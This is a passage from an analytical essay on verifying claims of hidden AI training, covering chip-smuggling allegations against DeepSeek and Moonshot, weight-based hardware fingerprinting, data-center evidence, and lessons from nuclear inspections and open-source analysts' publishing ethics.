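News outlets repeated the claims in stronger terms. Cyber Daily's *DeepSeek allegedly used banned chips, says Scale AI CEO* (2025) turned Wang's claim that DeepSeek had the chips into a claim that it had used them. The Express Tribune wrote that Wang had "confirmed" the use of banned H100s. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* called the SemiAnalysis estimate "a finding".

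People also misread DeepSeek's own figure. The $6 million covered only the chips' time in training, but many took it to be the cost of developing the model. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The two figures are compatible, because a company can own far more chips than it uses for any one run.

A large stock of chips also had an innocent explanation. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s, an older chip, in 2021, before any export restrictions, and DeepSeek could have bought its H800s and H20s lawfully. Only the 10,000 H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate would be hard to explain this way.

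Nvidia responded that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. A year later, the chairman of a House committee said documents from Nvidia showed that the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical help (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Nvidia therefore probably knew more about DeepSeek's computing than most outsiders did, but it also had more to lose if DeepSeek had broken the rules.

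In June 2025 a US official discussed DeepSeek's alleged use of shell companies but declined to say whether it had evaded US export controls, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s is probably overstated, and he does not appear to have corrected it. It remains unclear whether DeepSeek had a smaller number of H100s.

### The "phantom" data centers

The next major claim concerned Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited "six people with knowledge of the matter" who said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. They said the chips had first gone to data centers in countries that could lawfully buy them, and that smugglers had then taken the servers apart and brought the parts into China.

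Other outlets repeated the story within hours. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) named its source in the headline, but a reader who saw several such articles could easily have mistaken them for separate investigations. Readers also could not tell whether the six people behind the original story had each seen part of the operation, which would be strong evidence, or had heard about it from the same colleague, which would be much weaker. They did not know the sources' motives either.

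According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Denies Claims Of DeepSeek Using Banned Blackwell AI Chips*, Nvidia responded that it hadn't "seen any substantiation or received tips" of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and its partners. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip.

Gizmodo noticed how specific this denial was. Nvidia said it had no evidence of one particular scheme, in which someone builds a data center as a decoy, dismantles it and rebuilds it elsewhere. It did not say that DeepSeek had no Blackwell chips. A data center that did ordinary business for a while before its owner sold the servers might not fit Nvidia's description.

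Outsiders could also learn little from Nvidia's lack of evidence. The Information reported that the servers stayed in place until an inspection was over. An inspector would have seen a normal data center whether or not the owner planned to dismantle it afterward, so passed inspections would fit both accounts. A second visit, or a check of the servers' serial numbers some months later, would have been a better test.

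In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official similarly told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. According to Arab News, which carried the story, the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official may have had separate intelligence, but The Information's sources could also have included people in the government.

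The official added that the United States expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. The warning may have been sincere, but it also meant that a failure to find such indicators would not count against the accusation.

### Traces in the published models

DeepSeek released the new model, V4, in April 2026, and at least one trace of its training remained. Like many Chinese developers, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November, Will DePue analyzed the weights of models from several companies.

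Before training starts, a developer fills the model with random numbers. Software generates them from a starting number, called a seed, and the result also depends on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched for the combination of seed and chip layout that best reproduced those traces. The smaller version of V4 matched a chip with 148 cores, the Blackwell B200 or B300. The larger version matched one with 152 cores, the GB200 or GB300.

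DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, enough that some would match by accident. He calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest matches for the six models he linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. Chance therefore does not plausibly explain these matches, although a mistake in the method still could.

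To check for such mistakes, DePue compared the results with 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and all 24 agreed. A method that was wrong 12 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 24 right, so this test alone doesn't establish a very low error rate. But DePue also reproduced the match for the smaller V4 on Blackwell chips. The method matched the newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies to Hopper, so it did not point to Blackwell in every case.

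DePue also estimated how many chips each training run had needed:

number of chips = 6 × active parameters × training tokens ÷ (chip speed × 0.35 × length of run)

Tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from, and active parameters are the weights it uses for each token. The chip speed is the theoretical maximum, and DePue assumed that chips achieve 35 percent of it. For the larger V4, the best estimate was 2,000 to 2,500 chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. The range is wide mostly because outsiders don't know how long the run lasted. The estimate is compatible with the "several thousand" in The Information's story.

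The analysis is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. It is slightly weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on them, because the traces come from the chip that generated the model's starting numbers, and DeepSeek could in principle have moved the model to other chips for training. DePue acknowledges that the traces do not show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them.

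The best innocent explanation is that DeepSeek rented the chips abroad. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), said the export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A customer in Shenzhen could log in to a data center in Malaysia without anyone moving a chip into China, and the model's weights would look the same as if the chips had been in China.

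The larger V4 does not fully fit the smuggling story. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information's sources had said that smugglers preferred servers with eight B200s because these were smaller and easier to move than racks of GB200s. The smaller V4 matches the chips in those servers, but the larger one matches the type that comes in the racks. This is only weak evidence for renting, since smugglers who preferred the servers may still have moved some racks.

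DeepSeek's use of Blackwell chips is therefore well supported, but the claims about the dismantled data centers and the site in Inner Mongolia remain unresolved. No US agency appears to have published a formal finding on either claim.

The weights also provide evidence on the older dispute about DeepSeek's chips. DeepSeek-V3's weights match the trace that Hopper chips leave, and DePue's formula gives an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for its training, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same trace, so the analysis can't show whether DeepSeek used the chips it named or how many others it had.

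Anyone with the computing power and the skill can repeat this analysis, so the analyst's motives matter much less than those of an unnamed official. But the analysis requires a published model, and a developer that wanted to hide a training run altogether would not publish the weights.

### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

A second Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, faced a more specific accusation in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He published no evidence with the post, and the administration he served was defending its export controls. But he made the accusation under his own name and gave a country and a type of chip, which others could try to check.

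News coverage soon dropped his "likely." Stan (2026), in *White House*, an article for The Next Web, attributed the claim by starting the headline with "White House:". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) leaves those two words out of its headline and so presents an official's accusation as an established fact. It has the same picture as Stan's article and the same time of publication to the second, which suggests that it is a copy rather than a second report.

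DePue's analysis of the weights later supported Kratsios's claim about Kimi K3's hardware. The model matched the GB200 or GB300, while Moonshot's January 2026 model had matched Hopper. The hardware claim therefore has two separate sources, the weights and whatever the government knew.

The claim about Thailand also has some support. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected to need 12 months or more between major releases, instead of the usual six, if it lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot was evidently relying on chips outside China, though not necessarily in Thailand.

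Whether Moonshot broke any rule is less clear. Kratsios said it had, but his post combined two acts that the rules may treat differently. Renting time on someone else's GB300s in Thailand could be lawful on Wu's reading of the controls. The legality of buying the servers is more doubtful. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials had worried for months that Chinese companies were acquiring Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries, and issued new guidance to close that gap. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know who owned the servers and when the owner bought them.

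### Planned data centers in Xinjiang

In July 2025 Bloomberg published an investigation that started from investment approvals, tenders and company filings rather than unnamed sources. The documents covered about 30 planned data centers in the deserts of western China. According to them, the owners intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules barred from China. Bloomberg also confirmed a construction site outside Yiwu, a county seat in Xinjiang, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*.

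That headline misstated Bloomberg's findings. The article below it describes chips that companies planned to install and discusses whether China could obtain them. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* was more accurate. It also reported that American officials doubted China could get so many banned chips, and that Nvidia had warned that smuggled products were a poor basis for a large data center. The officials and Nvidia both had reasons to be skeptical in public, since a successful project on this scale would have shown that the controls were failing.

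Bloomberg had little obvious stake in the result beyond wanting a striking story. The companies that wrote the documents had a larger one, because naming the best chips available could help them get land, power and official approval, whether or not they had a supplier. The many documents were not necessarily independent evidence, since developers competing for the same approvals may all have written what local officials wanted to read.

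The most innocent explanation is that some of the companies never got the chips and either gave up or installed others, perhaps Huawei's. Some might also have bought Nvidia chips legally after the US government loosened its restrictions on the H200 in 2026.

Satellite images could test part of the claim. At roughly 1.3 kilowatts per H100, 115,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts. RCR Wireless reports that most of this capacity was to go into one state-backed compound, which would then need at least 75 megawatts. An even split over 30 sites would put only 5 megawatts at each, which would be hard to recognize from above. If the compound had no cooling equipment for 75 megawatts years after the approvals, the plan had probably stalled. Cooling equipment on that scale would show that somebody had installed a lot of computers, but not who had made the chips.

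Bloomberg's claim that companies planned to use the chips stands. It is still unclear whether the companies installed them, and whether developers such as DeepSeek would use the sites for training, as expected.

### A serial number in Shanghai

A newer Bloomberg investigation found more direct evidence of the machines. Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) describes papers that two Chinese companies filed to secure financing. Shanghai Shuoyao put up a rack of GB300s as collateral for a loan of about $14 million, and Shanghai Kezhan listed a GB200 server. Both companies were using a large data center in Shanghai.

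The reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. This check could have exposed a fake, because an invented number would probably not have matched any record. The two companies had different lenders, so their papers were at least partly separate evidence. Unlike the developers in Xinjiang, the borrowers described equipment they said they already had.

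The loan papers could still be misleading, since a dishonest borrower could copy a serial number from a rack somewhere else. The size of the loan is also odd, because a rack of 72 Blackwell chips would be worth about $5 million at the price DePue uses, about $70,000 per chip. The rack may have cost far more in China, or the lender may have had other collateral. A visit by the lender or a dated photograph of the serial number plate would help rule out fraud. A US license would be an innocent explanation for the chips' presence, but none has been reported.

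Bloomberg connected the site to the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had been Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist because it saw a serious risk that the company had helped divert chips. Megaspeed says it did nothing wrong, and Bloomberg had no evidence that the company had sent the hardware to Shanghai. It is still unclear how the rack got there, but its presence is better documented than that of any chip in the Xinjiang plans.

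The loan papers identify one rack and one server. By DePue's estimates, even the smallest of the recent Chinese training runs on Blackwell needed about 500 chips, or seven full racks. The data center may hold many more chips than the papers identify, but the papers don't show whether anyone has trained a model there.

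## Who can settle a disputed claim

An inspector could probably settle the dispute over the GB300 rack in Shanghai in an afternoon by finding the rack and reading its serial number. Many nuclear disputes were not settled until someone inspected the site. Whoever controls a site can usually refuse entry unless a law or treaty already gives someone the right to enter.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

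In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed there to verify the freeze. American intelligence agencies shifted to searching for secret plants elsewhere. The retired CIA analyst Froscher explains in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019) that this was harder than watching a known site.

On August 17, 1998, the *New York Times* reported that U.S. intelligence agencies believed North Korea was building an underground site for a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from the used fuel. Unnamed officials said that satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountainside, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998). The agencies thought the project would take two to six years.

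Outsiders could do little to check the story. The newspaper placed the site 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon, but the village of Kumchang-ri lies to the northwest, and sharp commercial satellite images were not yet on sale. The government's evidence was also thin. Within a week, sources said there was "no hard information" tying the digging to any specific nuclear facility, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998).

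Lewis later argued in Arms Control Wonk (2014) that analysts suspected Kumchang-ri mainly because the engineering unit digging there had also worked at Yongbyon. He thought they had fitted the other details around this connection. Engineers who have built one nuclear plant may well build another, but a government might also send them to dig any large and important tunnel.

Some of the other details came from South Korea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* repeats reports of a high-voltage line, an artificial lake, a large military guard and an excavation big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. A South Korean opposition lawmaker said the wiring, the dam and the elite engineers there proved the site was nuclear, and predicted it would produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. An underground arms factory might have had all of these features too. In September,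 Quinones pointed out in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that North Korea put many kinds of facilities underground, and urged the United States to inspect this one before drawing conclusions.

Accounts differ on who in the government believed the claim. Froscher attributes the identification to the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose director had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons program whatever it signed. He thinks this conviction probably influenced the agency's analysis. But in August 1998, one of the sources said that experts at the agency had tentatively concluded the tunnels might be unrelated to the nuclear program. Both accounts could be true if people within the agency disagreed.

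North Korea at first asked for $300 million to let Americans in. The United States refused to pay for access, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. In the agreement of March 16, 1999, the United States promised a project to improve North Korean potato growing, and North Korea invited an American team to visit in May, with more visits to follow.

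The role of food aid is disputed. American officials insisted that it was humanitarian and had no connection to the visit. Froscher writes that North Korea allowed the visit in return for 400,000 tons of food. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* puts the aid that followed at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, the sum North Korea had originally demanded. North Korea was in a famine and the United States had pledged 500,000 tons the year before, so some of the food would probably have come anyway.

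Fourteen Americans visited the site from May 20 to 22, according to the State Department report reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). After a tour with a local official, they spent two days underground, crossing the tunnels several times by routes they chose themselves. They measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex. The digging was almost finished, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

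The State Department concluded that the complex contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. Its size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and not well suited to reprocessing. The false alarm had come from a government with spy satellites and secret sources.

The administration had some reason to want a clean result, because members of Congress had threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil it had promised North Korea in 1994. But fourteen people with cameras and measuring equipment were unlikely to miss a reactor. The finding also contradicted their own government's suspicion, which makes it more credible.

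The visiting team could not tell from an empty tunnel what North Korea had wanted it for. North Korean officials had first called it a food store and later said that it served national security. Nine months passed between the newspaper story and the visit, long enough for North Korea to abandon a plan. The layout counts against this explanation, because the digging was nearly complete and its shape did not suit a reactor. But the State Department acknowledged that North Korea could still adapt the site with "substantial modifications", so the right to return mattered. The U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the tunnels unchanged and empty a year later.

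The visit also gave no information about other sites. In the late 1990s, the United States was receiving reports that North Korea was obtaining centrifuge technology from Pakistan. The general belief that North Korea had not given up on nuclear weapons was therefore sound, even though the agencies were wrong about this mountain.

In *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, Albright and Faragasso (2026) identified a probable site, one kilometer from the tunnels, for testing the explosive parts of nuclear weapons. Officials from the region had told them that such a site existed, but not where it was. The firm Strategic Sentinel had earlier labeled the same place a missile launch site. Even if Albright and Faragasso are right, their finding doesn't support the 1998 claim, because that claim was about a reactor and the earliest image they cite is from 2010.

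### What the IAEA can do with a tip

The Kumchang-ri visitors worked for one government and had negotiated access to one site. The IAEA, by contrast, has standing agreements that let its inspectors regularly check the sites that states declare. To find undeclared sites, the agency relies on tips that intelligence agencies volunteer and on its own limited information, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

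An independent analyst can also send the agency a site's coordinates or publish them. Inspectors can check the site against the state's declarations and ask the state to explain it. But a tip does not give the agency access to the building, whoever it comes from. Syria never answered the agency's request to visit the textile mill at Al-Hasakah.

How far the agency can press depends on what the state has signed. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that makes it politically much easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites. Baker found no known major failure of inspections under these protocols, though a secret plant that nobody has found would not appear in the record. The older inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

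North Korea tested the older system soon after inspections began there in 1992. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium and offered to let the IAEA visit any site in the country. The agency's samples did not match the declaration. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of what looked like two camouflaged stores of nuclear waste. The waste could have helped inspectors determine how much plutonium North Korea had made. When the agency formally demanded access, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

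A state's refusal to allow a visit is weak evidence of guilt. North Korea resisted a visit to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, where it had no reactor to hide. A state may refuse because it has other military secrets, or because it hopes to be paid for access.

Partial access can leave a dispute unresolved. In September 1992, North Korea let the IAEA visit a suspected explosives test site at Yongbyon but would not let it take samples. North Korea said it used explosives there only to shape metal, and the agency could not prove otherwise.

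Some disputes have ended without an inspector. At Al-Hasakah, the engineer who built the mill was as good a source as an inspector. Lewis was surprised that he and his colleagues could judge the alleged enrichment site in Tehran largely from information online, in "stark contrast" to Kumchang-ri. But they also relied partly on someone who had visited the Tehran site, and at Kangson, North Korea's own photographs provided much of the evidence an inspector would have gathered.

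### Access to AI developers

No international body appears to do for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear programs. People who can see inside a leading developer have that access because the company agreed to it or because the law requires it.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

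OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with this kind of access could answer questions that can't be settled with satellite images. If an outsider accused Anthropic of training an undisclosed model in a particular building, METR's staff might be able to look at internal records or ask the engineers. How much they could then tell the public would depend partly on what counts as a narrow redaction. The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority, while METR relies on an agreement with the company it is examining.

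Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These penalties matter most to companies that sell in Europe. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers developers' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers are weakest before a model's release, which is when a hidden training run would take place.

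All of this access depends on knowing which company to examine. METR's staff at Anthropic cannot find out what is in an unmarked building in Inner Mongolia, and the Commission must know which developer to question. An analyst who found a suspicious data center with no known owner could give the coordinates to a government or a newspaper, but there is no inspectorate with a treaty right to ask for a visit. Even at a known company, evaluators might not learn of a project that managers kept out of company records, though six people with an employee's access have a better chance of hearing about it than anyone outside.

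Inspectors also need to get into a data center quickly. It took nine months to get into Kumchang-ri, but the delay did not matter much because a cavern keeps its shape and a reactor is very hard to remove without trace. In the same time, a developer could complete three training runs of 90 days each, delete the logs and switch the chips to answering customers' questions.

Baker draws a similar lesson from nuclear arms control. He recommends that governments start with a limited inspection system for AI and give it legal powers that they can extend quickly once they have the political will. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. He also thinks inspectors will need ways to check AI chips without seeing the owner's data or software. The visitors to Kumchang-ri had a simpler task, since they could film bare rock without learning trade secrets.

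### Counting turbines in Southaven

Even large objects in plain view can be hard to count from outside. xAI powers its Colossus 2 data center with gas turbines, each about the size of a single-family house. They are about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Because the turbines are on trailers, Mississippi treats them as mobile and let xAI run them for up to a year without an air permit. xAI also did not have to tell the state when it added more.

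The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 over 27 xAI gas turbines. Its lawyers reported on May 6, in the *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that aerial photographs from March 3 confirmed the 27 and that photographs from April 14 showed 33. The state's environmental department then put the number at 46, according to Mississippi Today's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits* (2026). xAI had told the department about the latest 19 only that week. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates 59, based on satellite images taken on May 13.

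Most of the difference between the figures of 33 and 46 seen in the same week came from the dates of the counts, not from turbines the campaigners had missed. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which the regulator published on July 30, lists the day xAI added each of the 69 turbines then at the site. The last column below shows the number of entries up to each date.

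| Date in 2026 | Count made at the time | Who made it | Turbines on the July list added by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 27 | NAACP, from aerial photographs | 27 |
| April 14 | 33 | NAACP, from aerial photographs | 37 |
| May 2 | 46 | State regulator, from xAI's report | 51 |
| May 13 | 59 | Cleanview, from satellite images | 58 |

The campaigners' April count was therefore about four turbines too low, and the regulator's May figure was about five too low. Some turbines may have been at the site on April 14 but not yet recognizable from the air. The list dates six turbines to May 2, so xAI's report to the state may have left out most of that day's arrivals. Cleanview's extra turbine could be a miscount, or xAI could have removed one before July, in which case it would not be on the list.

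The regulator's list is not an independent count either, because xAI's subsidiary supplied the entries, including the dates. The official document is more credible than a press statement, because the company signed it and faces consequences if it breaks the terms. But the better reason to trust the mid-May total is that Cleanview got nearly the same number from images.

An exact count still doesn't settle whether xAI broke the law. In the July order, the regulator and the company agreed that running the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's rules. The NAACP argues that federal law treats a turbine as stationary even when it is on a trailer. On October 30, a federal court refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

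Unlike someone looking for a hidden training run, the campaigners knew the address and the owner, and could get letters between xAI and the state from public records. The regulator could have required prompt reports from the start, but Rozier (2026) notes in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that xAI kept adding turbines without telling the state beforehand. The July order requires a report every two weeks on which turbines xAI has shut down.

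### Cheating or malfunction

Inspectors with regular access would also have trouble telling equipment failure from cheating. Some proposals for AI treaties, including the approach Baker examines, depend on mechanisms built into chips that would let inspectors check how owners use them. If a chip stopped reporting, inspectors could not tell from that alone whether it had failed or the owner had tampered with it or moved it to a secret site.

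Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors monitor 100,000 chips and that 2 percent fail each year. About 38 would stop responding in an average week. An owner who secretly removed another 10 a week would raise the average to 48. But if chips fail independently, 48 or more would fail by chance in about one week in 13, so one week with 48 losses would not justify an accusation.

Over a year, the inspectors would expect about 2,000 failures and see about 2,520, far more than chance could explain. They would know that something was wrong, but not whether the owner had removed chips, because a faulty batch or a bad software update could also cause 520 extra failures. If the owner had removed them, 520 chips would be about enough for the smallest of the recent Chinese training runs whose size DePue estimated.

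Inspectors would have to ask for the chips that had stopped reporting, because more data of the same kind would not show which explanation was right. An owner whose chips had failed could produce them for inspectors to match by serial number, but an owner who had moved them could not. This check would miss an owner who disabled the reporting mechanism and left the chips running in their racks, so inspectors would also have to test whether the chips still worked.

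North Korea's plutonium declaration raised the same difficulty in 1992. The mismatch with the IAEA's samples showed that the declaration was wrong or incomplete, but not how much plutonium it left out. Inspectors might have been able to determine the amount from the waste, but it was at the sites North Korea kept closed.

A treaty could reduce disputes by requiring owners to keep every failed chip and hand it over within a fixed time. Failing to do so would itself be a violation, whatever had happened to the chip. This would also burden honest owners, who would have to store broken hardware and would sometimes lose track of it. The treaty would therefore need an allowance for lost chips, and a cheat could divert chips slowly enough to stay within it. With an allowance of 0.1 percent a year, the owner of 100,000 chips could divert 100 a year and report them all as lost.

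## Publishing a claim and correcting it

Outsiders who suspect a hidden site usually can't send an inspector, so they have to decide what to tell the public without knowing for certain. Most nuclear analysts have made such decisions with little guidance. The Stanley Center, an American organization that works to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, published *Feeling the Burden* in 2022. It draws on 2020 interviews with 20 analysts and eight journalists who use open sources to study international security. The analysts overwhelmingly said they followed no ethical framework. The journalists were better prepared, because their profession has long had codes for weighing the public's need for information against the harm of publishing it.

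When the interviewers asked about ethics, many analysts talked about accuracy instead, but an accurate report can still do harm. One analyst recalled that colleagues had correctly located an explosion at an Iranian nuclear facility. A reporter then added that Iran had detained an international inspector the year before, alleging that the inspector had traces of nitrate on their hands. Every fact was correct, but readers could easily have concluded that an inspector had planted a bomb.

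### Whether to publish

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, is one of the better-known critics of amateur nuclear analysis. In *Understanding Nuclear Threats*, a presentation to advisers of the US energy secretary, Zegart (2023) warned that mistakes can go viral and take up officials' time, people can plant false evidence, states can learn what to hide, and crises can become harder to manage. But she also said that independent analysts add people and viewpoints, and that governments can share their findings freely because nothing in them is secret.

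The presentation began with an example of those benefits. On July 2, 2020, Iran's atomic energy organization released a photograph and described an "incident" at an "industrial shed" under construction. The building was actually the centrifuge assembly building at Natanz, and by July 8 Albright's institute had published satellite images of the damage. If independent analysts had kept quiet, Iran's description might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

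Staying silent can be the better choice when two countries are close to war. The Stanley Center (2021) describes an analyst who found evidence in February 2019 that an Indian missile strike had missed a terrorist camp in Pakistan. India said it had destroyed the camp. The analyst decided not to publish, fearing that doing so could push the two countries toward war. As a result, someone able to challenge a government's doubtful claim did not do so.

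Keeping quiet may also achieve little if others have the same images. *Setting Your Moral Compass* (Hanham 2022), a workbook of ethical exercises for analysts, retells a real case with invented characters. In August 2017, while the American president was threatening North Korea, analysts saw dark objects on an airstrip at Pyongyang's airport. The objects could have been preparations for a missile launch, or just containers. The analysts did not publish, but someone else soon did, and North Korea launched a missile from the airport on August 29. The analysts later said they would decide the same way again. Their decision was reasonable, because they had only one image and a mistake might have encouraged an American attack.

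A simple formula shows how certain an analyst should be. Suppose that publishing a true claim does an amount of good B, and publishing a false one does an amount of harm H. Publishing does more good than harm on average only if the probability p that the claim is true meets this condition:

p > H / (B + H)

If a false accusation would do three times as much harm as a true one would do good, an accusation is justified only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be true. In the invented example of 1,000 data centers, a site had to fail three independent tests before its chance of hiding a forbidden training run was that high. Asking the owner privately does much less damage if the suspicion is wrong. If that damage is a tenth of the good that asking would do when the suspicion is right, a chance of about 9 percent is enough to justify asking.

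Nobody can measure B and H precisely, and they differ between nuclear sites and data centers. A false nuclear alarm can contribute to a confrontation between states, as the one about Kumchang-ri nearly did when members of Congress threatened to cut off North Korea's fuel oil. A false claim about a training run is more likely to hurt a company, which could lose customers and suppliers while it tried to prove that it had not trained a model, and might have to open logs that contain trade secrets.

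False alarms also make later warnings less believable. One of the Stanley Center's interviewees feared that the field would lose the confidence of the people it wanted to persuade if it made too many early mistakes. But waiting to publish is riskier for AI than for most nuclear sites, because an enrichment plant is usually still there a year later, while a training run may be over in three months.

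Analysts also have options between publishing everything and keeping silent. Hanham suggests waiting for another image, publishing only some of the findings, working with an experienced journalist, or showing the evidence to a small audience. Albright's institute took a middle course on Natanz in 2002, when it wrote only that the site might hold an enrichment plant.

Analysts can lose control of a finding even when they release only part of it. In another of Hanham's disguised cases, an analyst found deep excavation at the nuclear complex of a state with undeclared weapons. The analyst kept the image private but helped with and fact-checked a small article. Another institution noticed the article and published the image. Images from other companies followed, and a senior analyst called the result "an international incident".

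### Whom to consult first

Most analysts in the Stanley Center's interviews showed difficult findings to peers they trusted, usually informally. Friends in the same field are quick to reach, but they may share the author's assumptions. Open Nuclear Network, a group that analyzes nuclear risks, planned a stricter process. *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (Hanham and Shin, 2020) describes a structured internal review with "red teaming", in which colleagues try to break the argument, and advice from trusted outsiders.

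Consulting one outside expert may not be enough. When Albright's institute defended its estimate of the Khushab reactor's power, it cited an expert on assembling such reactors, but Cochran's examples then contradicted that expert. Asking someone who already doubted the estimate would have been better.

Government officials may know something an analyst can't. One analyst tracking a terrorist organization in Africa accidentally found a military operation by the United States and its allies, and readily agreed when a contact asked for it not to be published. Another analyst found what looked like a large undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear work. Officials clearly wanted a delay, probably because they were negotiating access for inspectors. The analyst published anyway, and inspectors still got in.

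The outcome in Iran shows that an official's request is not always a good reason to delay publication, though it doesn't show that publication helped, since the negotiations might have succeeded without it. Officials may also want to avoid embarrassment, so an analyst can reasonably ask what harm publication would do and how long the delay would last.

The person or company under suspicion should usually get a chance to answer too. Hanham describes researchers tracing a ship they suspected of carrying North Korean fuel. According to the records, its owner was a 72-year-old Cambodian man who lived in a one-room house. The ship had cost more than $1 million. The researchers took the case to an international news organization. Its local reporter found the man, who said he did not know anyone had bought a ship in his name. The news organization published the documents linking him to the ship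 along with his account.

The records were genuine, but the obvious conclusion from them was probably wrong. The owner named in a data center's permit could mislead analysts in the same way, since companies often use obscure holding companies. Warning the owner before publication does give a guilty developer time to delete logs or move chips. An analyst who fears this can first save copies of the public evidence and inform a regulator, then give the owner a short deadline to respond. This won't protect the logs, but the analyst had no access to them before the warning either.

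### How a caveat disappears

Analysts usually state some of their doubts, but readers often don't learn of them. This happened in November 2018 with work by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank that later examined the accusation against China. CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* reported that researchers had located 13 of an estimated 20 undeclared North Korean missile bases.

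Much of that work was throwing out bad claims. News reports and defectors had named more than 65 places as missile bases. CSIS found the count far too high because sources had repeated one another, mistaken air-defense sites for missile bases, and used several names for the same place.

A companion report covered one base, Sakkanmol, 135 kilometers northwest of Seoul. CSIS described it as active and reasonably well maintained, with seven underground facilities for short-range missiles and their launchers. The researchers had seen "only minor infrastructure changes" there since Kim Jong Un came to power in 2011.

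The *New York Times* covered the study on the day of its release in a story headlined *In North Korea, missile bases suggest a great deception*, which other outlets, such as Pulse, carried under the same headline. The reporters, David Sanger and William Broad, wrote that North Korea was "moving ahead with its ballistic missile program at 16 hidden bases". They contrasted the country's offer to dismantle a launch site with continuing improvements at "more than a dozen" others.

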